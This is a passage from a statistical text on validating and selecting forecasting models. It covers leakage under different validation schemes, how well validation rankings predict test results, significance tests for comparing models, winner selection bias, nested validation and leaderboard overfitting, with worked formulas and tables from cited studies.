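In Schnaubelt's experiment on the US stock market, leakage differed between models. The models predicted whether a stock would do better than the median stock on a given day, using its returns over periods of one to 240 days. Schnaubelt drew 1,000 samples from the daily prices of S&P 500 companies between 1990 and 2015. Each sample had 250 stocks and about five years of data. The table gives the average bias in the share of wrong predictions, in percentage points. Negative values mean validation was too optimistic.

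| Scheme | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 10-fold | −0.50 | −0.89 | −0.43 |
| Blocked 10-fold | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.27 |
| Expanding rolling origin | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| Last 10% held out | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.15 |

All four schemes underestimated the error of every model, and most of that underestimate would cancel out when ranking the models. But shuffling gave the random forest an advantage of 0.46 percentage points over the neural network, compared with only about 0.05 points with a rolling origin. Half a point matters because, as Schnaubelt notes, models for this kind of task are typically right about 54% of the time, just four points better than guessing. A forecaster who shuffled the data could easily choose the forest when the network was better.

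A likely reason is that shuffling puts other stocks from the same day as the validation row into the training data. If stocks with similar past returns moved together that day, a random forest can learn the day's pattern and apply it to the held-out stock. The two other models are less able to fit such local patterns. Blocked folds keep each day's stocks together, which is consistent with their smaller bias.

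Leakage can also differ between models because they use different inputs, as in the forecasts for the solar plant in Porto. If models with and without the plant's past output were compared on shuffled folds, past output would look more useful than it is.

Changing conditions may also bias the error estimate more for one model than for another. When Schnaubelt made the average level of a series jump, the typical estimation error with an expanding rolling origin was 10.5 points for linear regression and 16.8 for a random forest. A forest averages target values from its training data, so it cannot forecast a value outside their range. If the series moves to a new level only in the test period, no split of the earlier data can measure how much worse the forest will do.

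In the experiment where the lag coefficients shrank, the series became harder to predict over time, so validation on earlier data was too optimistic about any model that relied on the lags. It would not be too optimistic in the same way about a model that always forecasts the average, because that model doesn't use the lags. Validation would probably still rank two regressions with similar lags correctly, but it could overstate their advantage over the average forecast.

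A forecaster can check for unequal leakage by validating the candidates with both shuffled folds and a rolling origin. If shuffling lowers all the errors by about the same amount, leakage is unlikely to have changed the ranking. If it lowers the error of one type of model much more than the others, the rolling-origin ranking is safer to use, unless the early rounds put that type of model at a disadvantage by having too little training data.

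### Rank correlations in recommender systems

In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) measured rank correlation for recommender systems rather than numerical forecasts. These systems predict which item, such as a film or a product, a user will choose next. The study used eight datasets and three kinds of neural network, each with 104 to 108 settings.

The test period contained the latest 10% of all interactions, and the main task was to predict each user's last choice in it. The score was higher when the correct item appeared nearer the top of a list of ten. Gusak and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ between validation and test scores for several validation methods. The table shows the average τ over the eight datasets and the corresponding share of model pairs in the wrong order.

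| Validation task | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's last choice in the period just before the test | 0.79 | 10.5% |
| Every user's last choice before the test, whenever it was | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| The last choices of a random group of held-out users | 0.74 | 13% |
| Each user's first choice in the period just before the test | 0.57 | 21.5% |
| All of a user's choices in that period at once | 0.43 | 28.5% |

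The second and third tasks allow some leakage, because the training data can include other users' choices from after the one the model has to predict. This lowered τ by only 0.04 or 0.05. Changing what the model had to predict, while keeping the time order, lowered τ much more. A user's first choice after the cut usually follows a long break. In one dataset, the median time since the previous choice was about four days for first choices and 91 seconds for last choices, so a model that is good at predicting one may be poor at predicting the other.

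Individual datasets did not always follow the averages. Matching the test period gave the highest correlation on five of the eight datasets. On Amazon reviews of beauty products, validating on held-out users ranked the models better, even though the validation scores were much too high. The best setting of one network scored 0.074 in validation and 0.036 on the test, compared with 0.046 and 0.024 with the time-based split.

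These correlations are probably higher than a forecaster should expect when choosing among a few good models. The settings varied widely, with some networks many times larger than others, and it's easy to rank a very poor model below a good one. The study also doesn't report regret, so we can't tell how much the remaining mistakes would add to test error.

Gusak and colleagues also checked whether the final refit changes the ranking by comparing the models' scores on the same test data before and after retraining on the training and validation data together. With the time-based split or held-out users, τ between the two sets of scores was 0.6 to 0.9, so 5% to 20% of the pairs changed order. With every user's last choice as the validation data, τ was generally 0.4 to 0.6, so 20% to 30% of the pairs changed order. Some of these changes may come from randomness in training the networks, but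 that randomness will also affect forecasters who refit their chosen model.

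## How far a single validation window can mislead

A ranking of models on one validation window reflects both lasting differences between the models and chance events in that period. A model that adapts slowly will do well in a month of steady sales and badly in a month when sales jump, and both months may be atypical. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) points out that researchers often choose a model from a single run on a single window, usually the last part of the training data.

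### Lasting differences and accidents

Suppose model *i* has a true error $\mu_i$, which is its average over a long run of similar periods. Its measured error in one window is

$$\mu_i + c + \varepsilon_i$$

where *c* is the difficulty of that window, which affects all models equally, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an accident that affects only model *i*. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true errors across models and *s* the standard deviation of the accidents. The forecaster averages each model's error over *w* independent validation windows and compares the result with one test window of the same length.

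The validation and test errors have only the true errors in common, so their covariance across models is $t^2$. The variance is $t^2 + s^2/w$ for the validation errors and $t^2 + s^2$ for the test errors. The expected correlation is therefore about

$$\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{(t^2 + s^2/w)(t^2 + s^2)}}$$

If *t* and *s* are equal, the correlation is 0.50 with one validation window and 0.63 with four. Even an unlimited number of windows would raise it only to 0.71, because chance also affects the test period. If the errors are normally distributed, validation and test results rank one pair of models in three in opposite orders at a correlation of 0.50, and one pair in four at 0.71.

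Validation error predicts true error better than these figures suggest. With four windows, the validation errors have a correlation of 0.89 with the true errors, but only 0.63 with the test errors.

A forecaster with several windows can estimate the ratio of *t* to *s* from the correlation between the models' errors in any two windows, which is $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$. If the shop's four windows have an average pairwise correlation of 0.2, *t* is half of *s*. The models' average errors over all four windows should then have a correlation of about 0.32 with their errors in the next month.

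### Closely matched models

The table shows what happens as the candidates become more alike. The last two columns show how far the chosen model's true error is above the best model's on average, assuming ten candidates with normally distributed errors.

| Spread of true errors (*t*) | Correlation, 1 window | Correlation, 4 windows | Correlation, unlimited windows | Loss, 1 window | Loss, 4 windows |
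|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*s* | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.32*s* | 0.09*s* |
| *s* | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45*s* | 0.16*s* |
| 0.5*s* | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.43*s* | 0.23*s* |
| 0.25*s* | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29*s* | 0.21*s* |

Dropping the poor models from a varied pool moves a forecaster down the table. The noise stays the same, but the remaining models differ less from one another, so the correlation falls.

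With one validation window, the loss from choosing the wrong model is largest when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise, and it falls when the models are nearly equal. A correlation near zero between validation and test error can therefore be harmless, which fits the low regret on most of the 3,111 series.

The lowest of many validation errors is usually too low, which the model does not account for. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) warns that this bias grows with the number of candidates compared on the same split.

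### Windows with shared accidents, and permanent change

Four windows from the same unusual year are not four independent pieces of evidence. If the accidents in any two validation windows have a correlation of *r*, the term $s^2/w$ in the formula becomes

$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(w-1)r]}{w}$$

With *t* = *s* and *r* = 0.5, four windows give a correlation of 0.55 with the test errors, and no number of windows can raise it above 0.58. This assumes that the unusual conditions end before the test period. If they continue with the same strength, the correlation rises to 0.83, because a model that did well under them will tend to do well again.

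A permanent change in the series alters the models' true errors. For example, a model with a fixed weekly pattern may be the best until the shop starts opening on Sundays. Let *g* be the correlation between the models' true errors before and after the change. If all the validation windows come before the change and the test period comes after, the formula for the correlation between validation and test error is multiplied by *g*. With *t* = *s* and *g* = 0.5, that correlation is 0.25 with one window and at most 0.35 however many windows are used.

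Extra windows can make validation error a worse predictor of test error if the change happened during the validation period. Suppose three of the four windows come before the change and one comes after. If the old true errors are unrelated to the new ones, the average over all four windows has a correlation of 0.19 with the test errors, compared with 0.50 for the last window alone. The three old windows help only if *g* is above about two thirds.

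Li separates the same two sources of error. If the validation windows cover a share β of *T* observations, the variance of the error estimate is on the order of $\sigma^2/(\beta T)$, so more coverage reduces it. But averaging cannot remove the error from conditions that none of the windows contain.

### Testing the difference between two models

Economists usually compare two forecasting models with the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works on the differences between the two models' losses, forecast by forecast, so anything that makes a day hard for both models largely cancels. For forecast *j*, let

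$$d_j = L(e_{1,j}) - L(e_{2,j})$$

where *L* is the loss, such as the squared or absolute error. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}^2/n}}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_k$$

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart. The sum accounts for the overlap between forecasts from neighbouring origins. In a large sample, two equally good models produce a statistic beyond ±1.96 5% of the time, so researchers call such a result significant at the 5% level.

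Suppose two models each make 100 one-day-ahead forecasts, and the first model's absolute errors are smaller by 0.3 loaves on average. If the daily differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2, so the gap is 1.5 standard errors. Two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The shop would need about 350 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3.

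Longer horizons make this harder. If the forecasts are for seven days ahead and the covariance falls linearly to zero over that span, $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is seven times as large. The statistic drops to 0.57, and the 100 forecasts carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. A holdout with one origin is worse still, because the forecaster can't compare origins to judge how much the result would vary.

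A significance test also misses many real differences. In its developer's simulations of monthly series, the app *4Cast Lab* chose among ten models by cross-validation, and the chosen model was then tested over 60 months. When the series was a random walk, the chosen model beat the naive forecast by luck in 21% to 25% of cases. Requiring a significant Diebold–Mariano result cut these false successes to 0–1%. But the test detected a real improvement in only 36% of cases when a predictor explained 30% of the monthly changes, and in only 5% of cases when the predictor explained 5% of them.

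The test is especially conservative here because the candidate models include the naive forecast as a special case. The Clark–West test, which corrects for this, detected the strong signal in 85% of cases, but it also gave false positives on up to 13% of random walks. A non-significant result is therefore often due only to the window being too short.

### Many series from the same weeks

A chain with 3,000 products has 84,000 forecast errors after a single 28-day window, which looks like plenty of evidence. But a snowstorm or a price rise can affect hundreds of products at once and favour the same model on all of them. If the loss differences for any two products have a correlation of *r*, then *N* products are worth

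$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. With *r* = 0.05, the 3,000 products are worth 20. Even with *r* = 0.01, they are worth only 97. A test that treats the products as independent would, with *r* = 0.05, use a standard error 12 times too small.

The forecaster can avoid this mistake by averaging the loss differences across all products for each date, then applying the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting series. Chance variation shared by the products remains in the averages, so the test accounts for it. Adding products reduces the effect of chance variation specific to each one, but reducing the effect of shared variation requires data from other weeks. The M5 competition scored every method on the same 28 days, so researchers had to retest the methods on other periods to see how much the ranking depended on those days.

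### Searching for a favourable split date

Economists have studied a related danger in testing whether a new predictor improves forecasts. They fit one model with the predictor and one without it, then compare the two models' forecasts from some split date onwards. No accepted rule fixes that date, so a researcher can try several and report the most favourable result.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often a useless predictor would look useful if a researcher tried every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and kept the most favourable one. A test at the 5% level gave a false success 15% of the time with one extra predictor and nearly 22% of the time with five. For a useless predictor, the most favourable split tends to come late and leave a short evaluation period, whereas a useful predictor is easiest to detect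 with an early split, which leaves a long one.

They also worked out a correction. With one extra predictor, the lowest *p*-value over all the splits must be below 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level. (A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the predictor is useless.)

In monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010, the gap between the yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds seemed to improve forecasts if the evaluation started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it started later. Its lowest *p*-value across start dates was 3.4%, which rose above 10% after correcting for the choice of start date. The dividend yield's lowest *p*-value was under 0.1% and remained significant after the correction.

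Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show that for stable linear relations, out-of-sample forecast comparisons are equivalent in large samples to conventional tests of the regression coefficients. Holding data back is therefore not a particularly good way to find out whether a predictor matters if the relation is stable. The reason to use a late evaluation period is that the relation may change, which their theory does not cover.

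Inoue and Rossi studied the same kind of search over the length of the training window. In simulations with 200 observations, a researcher who tried every length from 30 to 170 found false evidence of better forecasts 17.5% to 25% of the time. Trying just five lengths produced false evidence more than 13% of the time. They correct for this by calculating the test statistic for every length between 15% and 85% of the sample and comparing the largest with a stricter threshold, which is 2.75 instead of 1.96 in the basic two-sided comparison.

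Searching openly across window lengths can also reveal predictability that a single window would miss. With a ten-year training window, a model based on interest rates was significantly better than a random walk at forecasting exchange rates for Canada and Italy. When Inoue and Rossi considered all window lengths, they found much stronger evidence of predictability across their exchange-rate models, mostly with short windows. They suggest that the relationships were changing, which favours short training windows.

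Their test takes little compute for small regressions, but a forecaster with 50 neural networks could not refit them for every possible window. Forecasters also usually need to choose which of many models to deploy, and the test shows only whether one model is better at some window length. In most forecasting projects, it is more practical to fix the validation dates before looking at any results.

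### How often the chosen model beats a benchmark

The 59 M4 series in *4Cast Lab* show how these difficulties combine on real data. The app cross-validated models on the first 80% of each monthly series, using five folds and an expanding training set. It then compared the chosen model with a benchmark, usually the random walk, on the last 20%, typically about 62 months. The table gives the share of series with each result.

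| Horizon | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten models beat the benchmark | 78% | 83% | 85% | 68% |
| The chosen model beat the benchmark | 69% | 69% | 61% | 36% |
| The chosen model was significantly better | 44% | 47% | 39% | 8% |
| The chosen model was significantly worse | 5% | 7% | 8% | 17% |

At one month ahead, the chosen model was better in about two thirds of the series, but in a quarter of all series its lead could have been due to chance. At 12 months ahead, there were almost no significant improvements. One reason is that 62 months contain only about five non-overlapping 12-month spans, which gives the significance test little independent data.

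Another problem, besides noise in validation, was that the models forecast the level of each series. Cross-validation sometimes picked a flexible model, and later values then fell outside the range of its training data. When the models instead forecast the change in each series, the chosen model beat the benchmark in 86% of series at one month and 41% at 12 months. The benchmark was also harder to beat here, because it was nearly always a random walk with a trend. The chosen model beat a plain random walk in 61% of series at 12 months.

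Results from a long test period can still depend on one event, as they do for the US unemployment rate. Cross-validation on data up to early 2010 selected linear models at all four horizons. Over the next 15 years, their RMSE was 9% to 35% higher than the random walk's. But the jump in unemployment from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020 dominated the errors, and the Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference at any horizon. Gradient boosting, a method based on decision trees, had an error 19% below the random walk's at 12 months, but this isn't convincing evidence for it either, for the same reason.

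### More windows

Using more validation windows reduces the effect of chance on the results. The gain can be large on single series, as the single holdout's high regret on the 3,111 series showed. Automated forecasting tools also use more than one window. For example, AutoGluon's "best quality" setting uses two to set the weights of its models, according to *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025).

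More validation windows do not always help. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared one to five windows on 50 datasets with 90,000 series in total. Methods that combined models in complex ways gained from extra windows, but choosing the single best model worked best with only the latest window. Bosch and colleagues suggest that older data was less informative about the test period, which corresponds to a low *g* in the model above.

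The size of the datasets may also have contributed. They had 1,800 series each on average, so much of the noise specific to each series had already averaged out within one window. Another possible reason is that the study made its test forecasts with the models fitted for the latest window, without a final refit. The scores for that window came from the same models that were tested, while the older scores came from other fits. A forecaster with one series should still use several windows, but one with thousands of series may gain little from adding much older ones.

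### Preferring the simpler model

When the leading models are too close to separate, a common rule is to choose the simplest one whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error should come from the Diebold–Mariano test, because it measures the uncertainty in the difference between the models' errors. In the example with 100 forecasts, the shop would reject a simple model whose error is 0.3 loaves above the lowest when the standard error is 0.2, but would keep it for the seven-day forecasts, where the standard error is 0.53.

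The M4 results give some support for this. The table shows the average MASE from always using linear regression and from using whichever of the ten models cross-validation chose.

| Horizon | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, forecasting levels | 0.59 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| Chosen model, forecasting levels | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Linear regression, forecasting changes | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
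| Chosen model, forecasting changes | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.31 |

Choosing a model by cross-validation gave a clearly lower error than linear regression in only one of the eight comparisons. But these were short series with only their own past values as inputs, which suits simple models. The one-standard-error rule can also choose too simple a model when data are scarce, because with a large standard error almost any simple model qualifies, including one that ignores a real pattern such as the effect of Christmas.

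### Averaging instead of choosing

The forecaster can also avoid the choice by averaging the models' forecasts. If two unbiased models have RMSEs of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the mean squared error of the average forecast is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

Suppose the two models have RMSEs of 10 and 11 loaves. If their errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.8, averaging their forecasts gives an RMSE of 9.96, slightly lower than the better model's. With *r* = 0.9, the RMSE is 10.23. Choosing one model would match 10.23 on average only if validation picked the better model at least 77% of the time.

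Bosch and colleagues measured the gain from combining 11 models, from exponential smoothing to neural networks. The table shows errors relative to the median of all the models' forecasts, and lower is better. Quantile forecasts give several levels for each date, such as the sales figure that the shop has a 90% chance of staying below. The last column shows the errors after Bosch and colleagues removed the five best models.

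| Method | Point forecasts | Quantile forecasts | Quantile forecasts, six weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single model with the best validation score | 1.026 | 1.001 | 1.058 |
| Average weighted by validation score | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Greedy ensemble | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Linear model of the forecasts | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Nonlinear model of the forecasts | 1.033 | 1.011 | 1.002 |
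| Several combinations combined again | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

A greedy ensemble starts empty and repeatedly adds whichever model most reduces the validation error of the average. It can add a model more than once, which gives that model more weight. With all 11 models, its error was about 5% lower than that of the single chosen model. Choosing one model was no better than taking the median, which needs no validation data.

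The results also show the limits of learning from noisy validation scores. The nonlinear combinations, which can fit noise most easily, did slightly worse than the median. Some of the other figures are too favourable because the table shows, for each type of method, the variant with the best average rank on the test data. Bosch and colleagues tried 18 linear variants but only one way of choosing a single model. The method in the final row also had only one variant, so it gained no such advantage, but in the main experiments it took minutes to train instead of seconds.

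*TW3Cast* combines choosing a model with averaging models. When a blend of the two largest types of model comes within 5% of the winner on validation data, the system uses the blend, on the grounds that "a win by a hair is usually backtest noise". Even with this safeguard, the selection procedure ranked 38.0 on average among about 130 entries across all 97 tasks in a public benchmark, behind the best single model at 33.8.

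On the 27 tasks where the final system kept this procedure, the average rank was 19.8, compared with 28.1 for the same single model. For most of the other tasks, the final system used fine-tuned models or equal-weight averages. Equal weights leave fewer quantities to estimate, so the validation data is needed only to choose which models to average.

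## Why the best validation score is usually too good

A forecaster who compares many models usually reports only the winner's error. That model won partly because it is accurate and partly because it was lucky in the validation window, and only the accuracy carries over to the test period. The winner's validation error is therefore too low on average, even when each candidate's error estimate is unbiased. This selection bias comes from the comparison, so it remains even after the forecaster has removed all leakage and matched the validation window to the forecast.

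### The size of the bias

Suppose *N* models all have the same true error μ. Model *i* has a validation error of $\mu - Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is its luck in that window. The $Z_i$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The lowest validation error is then μ minus the largest $Z_i$. For any positive number λ,

$$e^{\lambda E[\max Z_i]} \le E\left[e^{\lambda \max Z_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\left[e^{\lambda Z_i}\right] = N e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$$

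The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of *N* positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

$$E[\max Z_i] \le \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}/s$, which leaves

$$E[\max Z_i] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

For 50 models, the bound is 2.80*s*, but the lowest validation error is actually 2.25*s* below the true error on average. If all 50 are equally good, with a true error of 0.550, and *s* is 0.010, the lowest validation error averages about 0.528. The table uses the same true error and *s*.

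| Models compared | Upper bound on the bias | Average bias | Winner's validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18*s* | 0.56*s* | 0.544 |
| 10 | 2.15*s* | 1.54*s* | 0.535 |
| 50 | 2.80*s* | 2.25*s* | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 3.72*s* | 3.24*s* | 0.518 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of models but in direct proportion to the noise. Averaging over four independent windows halves *s*, so the best score among 1,000 models on four windows has a smaller bias (0.016) than the best among 50 models on one window (0.022).

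Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, simulated the effect with 100 observations whose class was decided by a coin toss, so no model could have a true error below 0.5. Guan chose the penalty in a logistic regression by five-fold cross-validation, and the chosen penalty's validation error averaged 0.456 with 10 inputs and 0.445 with 2,000.

### Similar candidates

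Forecasting models rarely have independent luck. Shared luck does not affect the ranking, so if the luck of any two models has a correlation of *r*, only the individual part, with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1-r}$, causes selection bias. For 50 models the average bias becomes

$$2.25\,s\sqrt{1-r}$$

With *r* = 0.9, the bias is 0.71*s*, and the best model's validation score is 0.543 instead of 0.528. Comparing these 50 models causes about as much bias as comparing two or three independent ones.

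In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) observed that models tested on popular image benchmarks make extremely similar predictions, and proved that this similarity protects against overfitting to a reused test set. Fifty regressions on the same lags probably get the same protection. A pool that mixes exponential smoothing, decision trees and neural networks will have more selection bias, but also more real differences between models.

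### Optimism without a bad choice

In the example with 50 equal models, the winner's score is 0.022 too low, but the regret is zero because every choice is equally good. The next table compares the bias with the regret for the earlier example with ten candidates and one validation window.

| Spread of true errors (*t*) | How far the winner's score is too low | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54*s* | 0 |
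| 0.25*s* | 1.49*s* | 0.29*s* |
| *s* | 1.09*s* | 0.45*s* |
| 2*s* | 0.69*s* | 0.32*s* |

The winner's validation score is most misleading when the candidates are equally good and the choice between them doesn't matter. A forecaster can correct the score by moving it a fraction $s^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of the way towards the average score of all the candidates, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score and $t$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true errors. If $t$ equals $s$, the average is 0.550 and the winner scores 0.530, the best estimate of the winner's true error is 0.540.

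*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) makes the same distinction for model settings. It defines overtuning as the test error of the current choice minus the lowest test error of any setting that had the best validation score at some point in the search. It divides this difference by the search's largest reduction in test error from the first setting. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 0.60, a later leader reaches 0.50, and the final choice has 0.51. The search has then lost a tenth of its largest gain. If the final choice had a test error of 0.62, it would be worse than the first setting.

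Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, none of them specific to time series. Among runs that at some point found a setting noticeably better than the first, about 60% had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a setting worse than the first. They also describe an experiment on 64 datasets that compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation had a larger gap between validation and test scores, but slightly better test scores.

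Selection bias does make the choice of model worse when some types of model get more attempts than others. Suppose a forecaster tries 200 settings of a neural network, all with a true error of 0.550, and a single exponential smoothing model with a true error of 0.540. If *s* is 0.010 and the validation scores are independent, at least one network setting will have a lower validation error than the smoothing model about 95% of the time. Guan gives a similar warning about comparing a method with one tuning parameter to a method with five.

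### Nested validation

Nested validation scores the whole procedure of choosing a model. At each outer origin, the forecaster compares all the candidate models on windows that end before that origin, then uses the winner to forecast the next window. This outer window has no influence on the choice, so its score has no selection bias.

The shop could use its last four 28-day windows as outer windows and choose the model for each one from the four windows before it. The inner windows are mostly the same from one round to the next, so the shop can reuse their fits. With 50 candidates, the whole procedure, including the final choice of a model to deploy, takes forecasts from eight origins, or 400 fits. An ordinary rolling origin with four windows takes 200 fits, and nested five-fold cross-validation, which cannot reuse fits in this way, takes 1,250.

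The procedure also leaves less data for training. For the shop, the earliest round trains on 1,717 days instead of 1,829, which hardly matters. But with 60 monthly observations and three-month windows, the first training set shrinks from 48 months to 36. By the inequality in Li, any scheme that keeps the time order must shrink its smallest training set to get this extra coverage.

The four rounds may also choose four different models, which can make the result hard to interpret. Their average error estimates how well the shop's method of choosing a model works, and the model it finally deploys may do better or worse.

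Guan proposes a correction that takes less computation because it needs no new fits. The forecaster divides the validation errors into two halves, finds the best model on each half, and measures how much worse that model does on the other half. The estimated bias is the average deterioration divided by √2, because half as much data makes the scores √2 times as noisy. In the coin-toss simulations, this correction raised the average estimates from 0.456 and 0.445 to 0.494 and 0.491.

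The earlier example of models A and B shows the calculation. A is best on the two older windows, with an average RMSE of 20, and scores 25 on the two newer ones. B is best on the newer windows, with 23.5, and scores 22 on the older ones. The winners' scores therefore worsen by an average of 1.75 on the other windows. The estimated bias is 1.24, and adding it to A's winning score of 22.5 gives 23.7. With so few windows, this correction is very noisy. Guan's theory also assumes independent observations, so a forecaster should divide the data by window rather than by day.

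### An untouched final period

The simplest defence is to hold out a test period and score only the selected model on it. With the numbers above, this replaces a score that is too low by 0.022 on average with an unbiased one that is typically off by 0.010 in either direction.

Holding out the final period means that the most recent data plays no part in choosing the model. Schneider and colleagues cite Lévesque's 2018 study of 118 datasets, in which holding out a further set for the final selection led to worse models. The final period can also serve as a test only once. If the shop dislikes the result, changes the model and scores it again on the same weeks, those weeks have become another validation window.

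### Testing the winner against a benchmark

A forecaster may only want to know whether the best of many candidates really beats a benchmark, such as the naive forecast. If 50 candidates are all exactly as good as the benchmark and their results are independent, at least one will pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level 92% of the time. The econometrician Halbert White published a test in 2000, the reality check, that allows for the search:

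1. For each date, subtract each candidate's loss from the benchmark's loss. Let $\bar{d}_k$ be candidate *k*'s average difference over the *n* dates.
2. Compute $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar{d}_k$, which measures the lead of the best candidate.
3. Draw a new sample of dates in blocks of consecutive days, using the same dates for every candidate, and compute the new averages $\bar{d}^*_k$.
4. Compute $V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar{d}^*_k - \bar{d}_k)$. The subtraction shows how large the best lead would be if no candidate were truly better or worse than the benchmark.
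5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The *p*-value is the share of samples in which *V\** is at least as large as *V*.

Every candidate uses the same dates, so the samples preserve the correlations between models, and the winner needs a smaller lead among 50 similar models than among 50 unrelated ones. With 50 independent candidates, it needs a lead of about 3.1 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single candidate. At that threshold, a candidate with a true lead of three standard errors would pass less than half the time. The forecaster also has to keep the forecasts of every model tried, including those discarded early on.

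Bad candidates can make the reality check too strict. Step 4 treats even a very poor model as if it were as good as the benchmark, so a poor model with erratic losses raises the threshold the others must pass. Peter Reinhard Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each average difference by its standard error and by preventing clearly inferior models from raising the threshold. A model counts as clearly inferior if its average performance is more than $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$ standard errors below the benchmark's, where $n$ is the number of forecasts. For a year of daily forecasts, that is 1.88 standard errors.

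Neither test shows which of several good models is best, or how large the selected model's error will be. Both tests also assume that the models' relative performance is stable, so a small *p*-value does not protect against a change after the validation period.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu proposed the probability of backtest overfitting, a measure of how often selection fails, mainly for trading strategies. The forecaster divides the validation record into an even number of blocks, chooses the best model on half of them, and finds its rank on the other half. The forecaster repeats this for every way of choosing half the blocks, which gives 70 combinations for eight blocks and 12,870 for 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of combinations in which the chosen model ranks below the median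 on the other half.

The calculation needs only each model's stored errors, so it takes little compute. But it treats old and new blocks as interchangeable, and many of its combinations choose a model on later blocks and score it on earlier ones. A gradual change in the series therefore affects the result differently than it would affect a real forecast. Each half is also noisier than the full record the forecaster will use to choose a model.

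Most importantly, the measure ignores the size of the loss. If all the candidates are equally good, the chosen model falls below the median about half the time, so the probability of overfitting is around 50% even though the choice makes no difference. A forecaster should therefore also calculate the regret on the other half.

### Repeated use of a leaderboard

The bound $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$ assumes that the forecaster fixes all the candidates in advance. On a public leaderboard, contestants see one score before they prepare the next entry, and can learn much more about the hidden data. Suppose a contest scores 28 days of one product's sales by mean squared error. A contestant submits a forecast, then submits it again with the first day's forecast raised by one loaf. If *e* was the original error on that day, the score changes by

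$$\frac{(e-1)^2 - e^2}{28} = \frac{1-2e}{28}$$

The contestant can solve this for *e* to learn the day's actual sales. After 29 entries, the contestant knows all 28 values and can submit a perfect public forecast. This is impractical in a contest with thousands of products, but a contestant could still raise all the Saturday forecasts to see whether they were too low.

A contestant can overfit without recovering individual values. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson detection contest with nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score, and ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one.

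As a remedy, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in *The Ladder* (2015) a leaderboard that updates a contestant's best score only when a new entry beats it, and rounds the score. This hides most of the small changes contestants could exploit. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that still allows severe overfitting when the leaderboard uses a small sample.

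Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback further, to a yes or no on whether an entry is the best so far. With 50 entries, there are about 14 million possible patterns of answers up to the seventh improvement, so the search can lead to at most that many different models. For *K* possible models and *n* independent examples, the gap between validation and true accuracy is at most

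$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

except with probability δ. They allow a total failure probability of 5%, divided equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 examples, the limit for the seventh is 4.7 percentage points. Forecast errors from the same few weeks are not independent, though. If they were worth only 100 independent examples, the formula would give 33 points, which is no useful protection.

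### Little overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests

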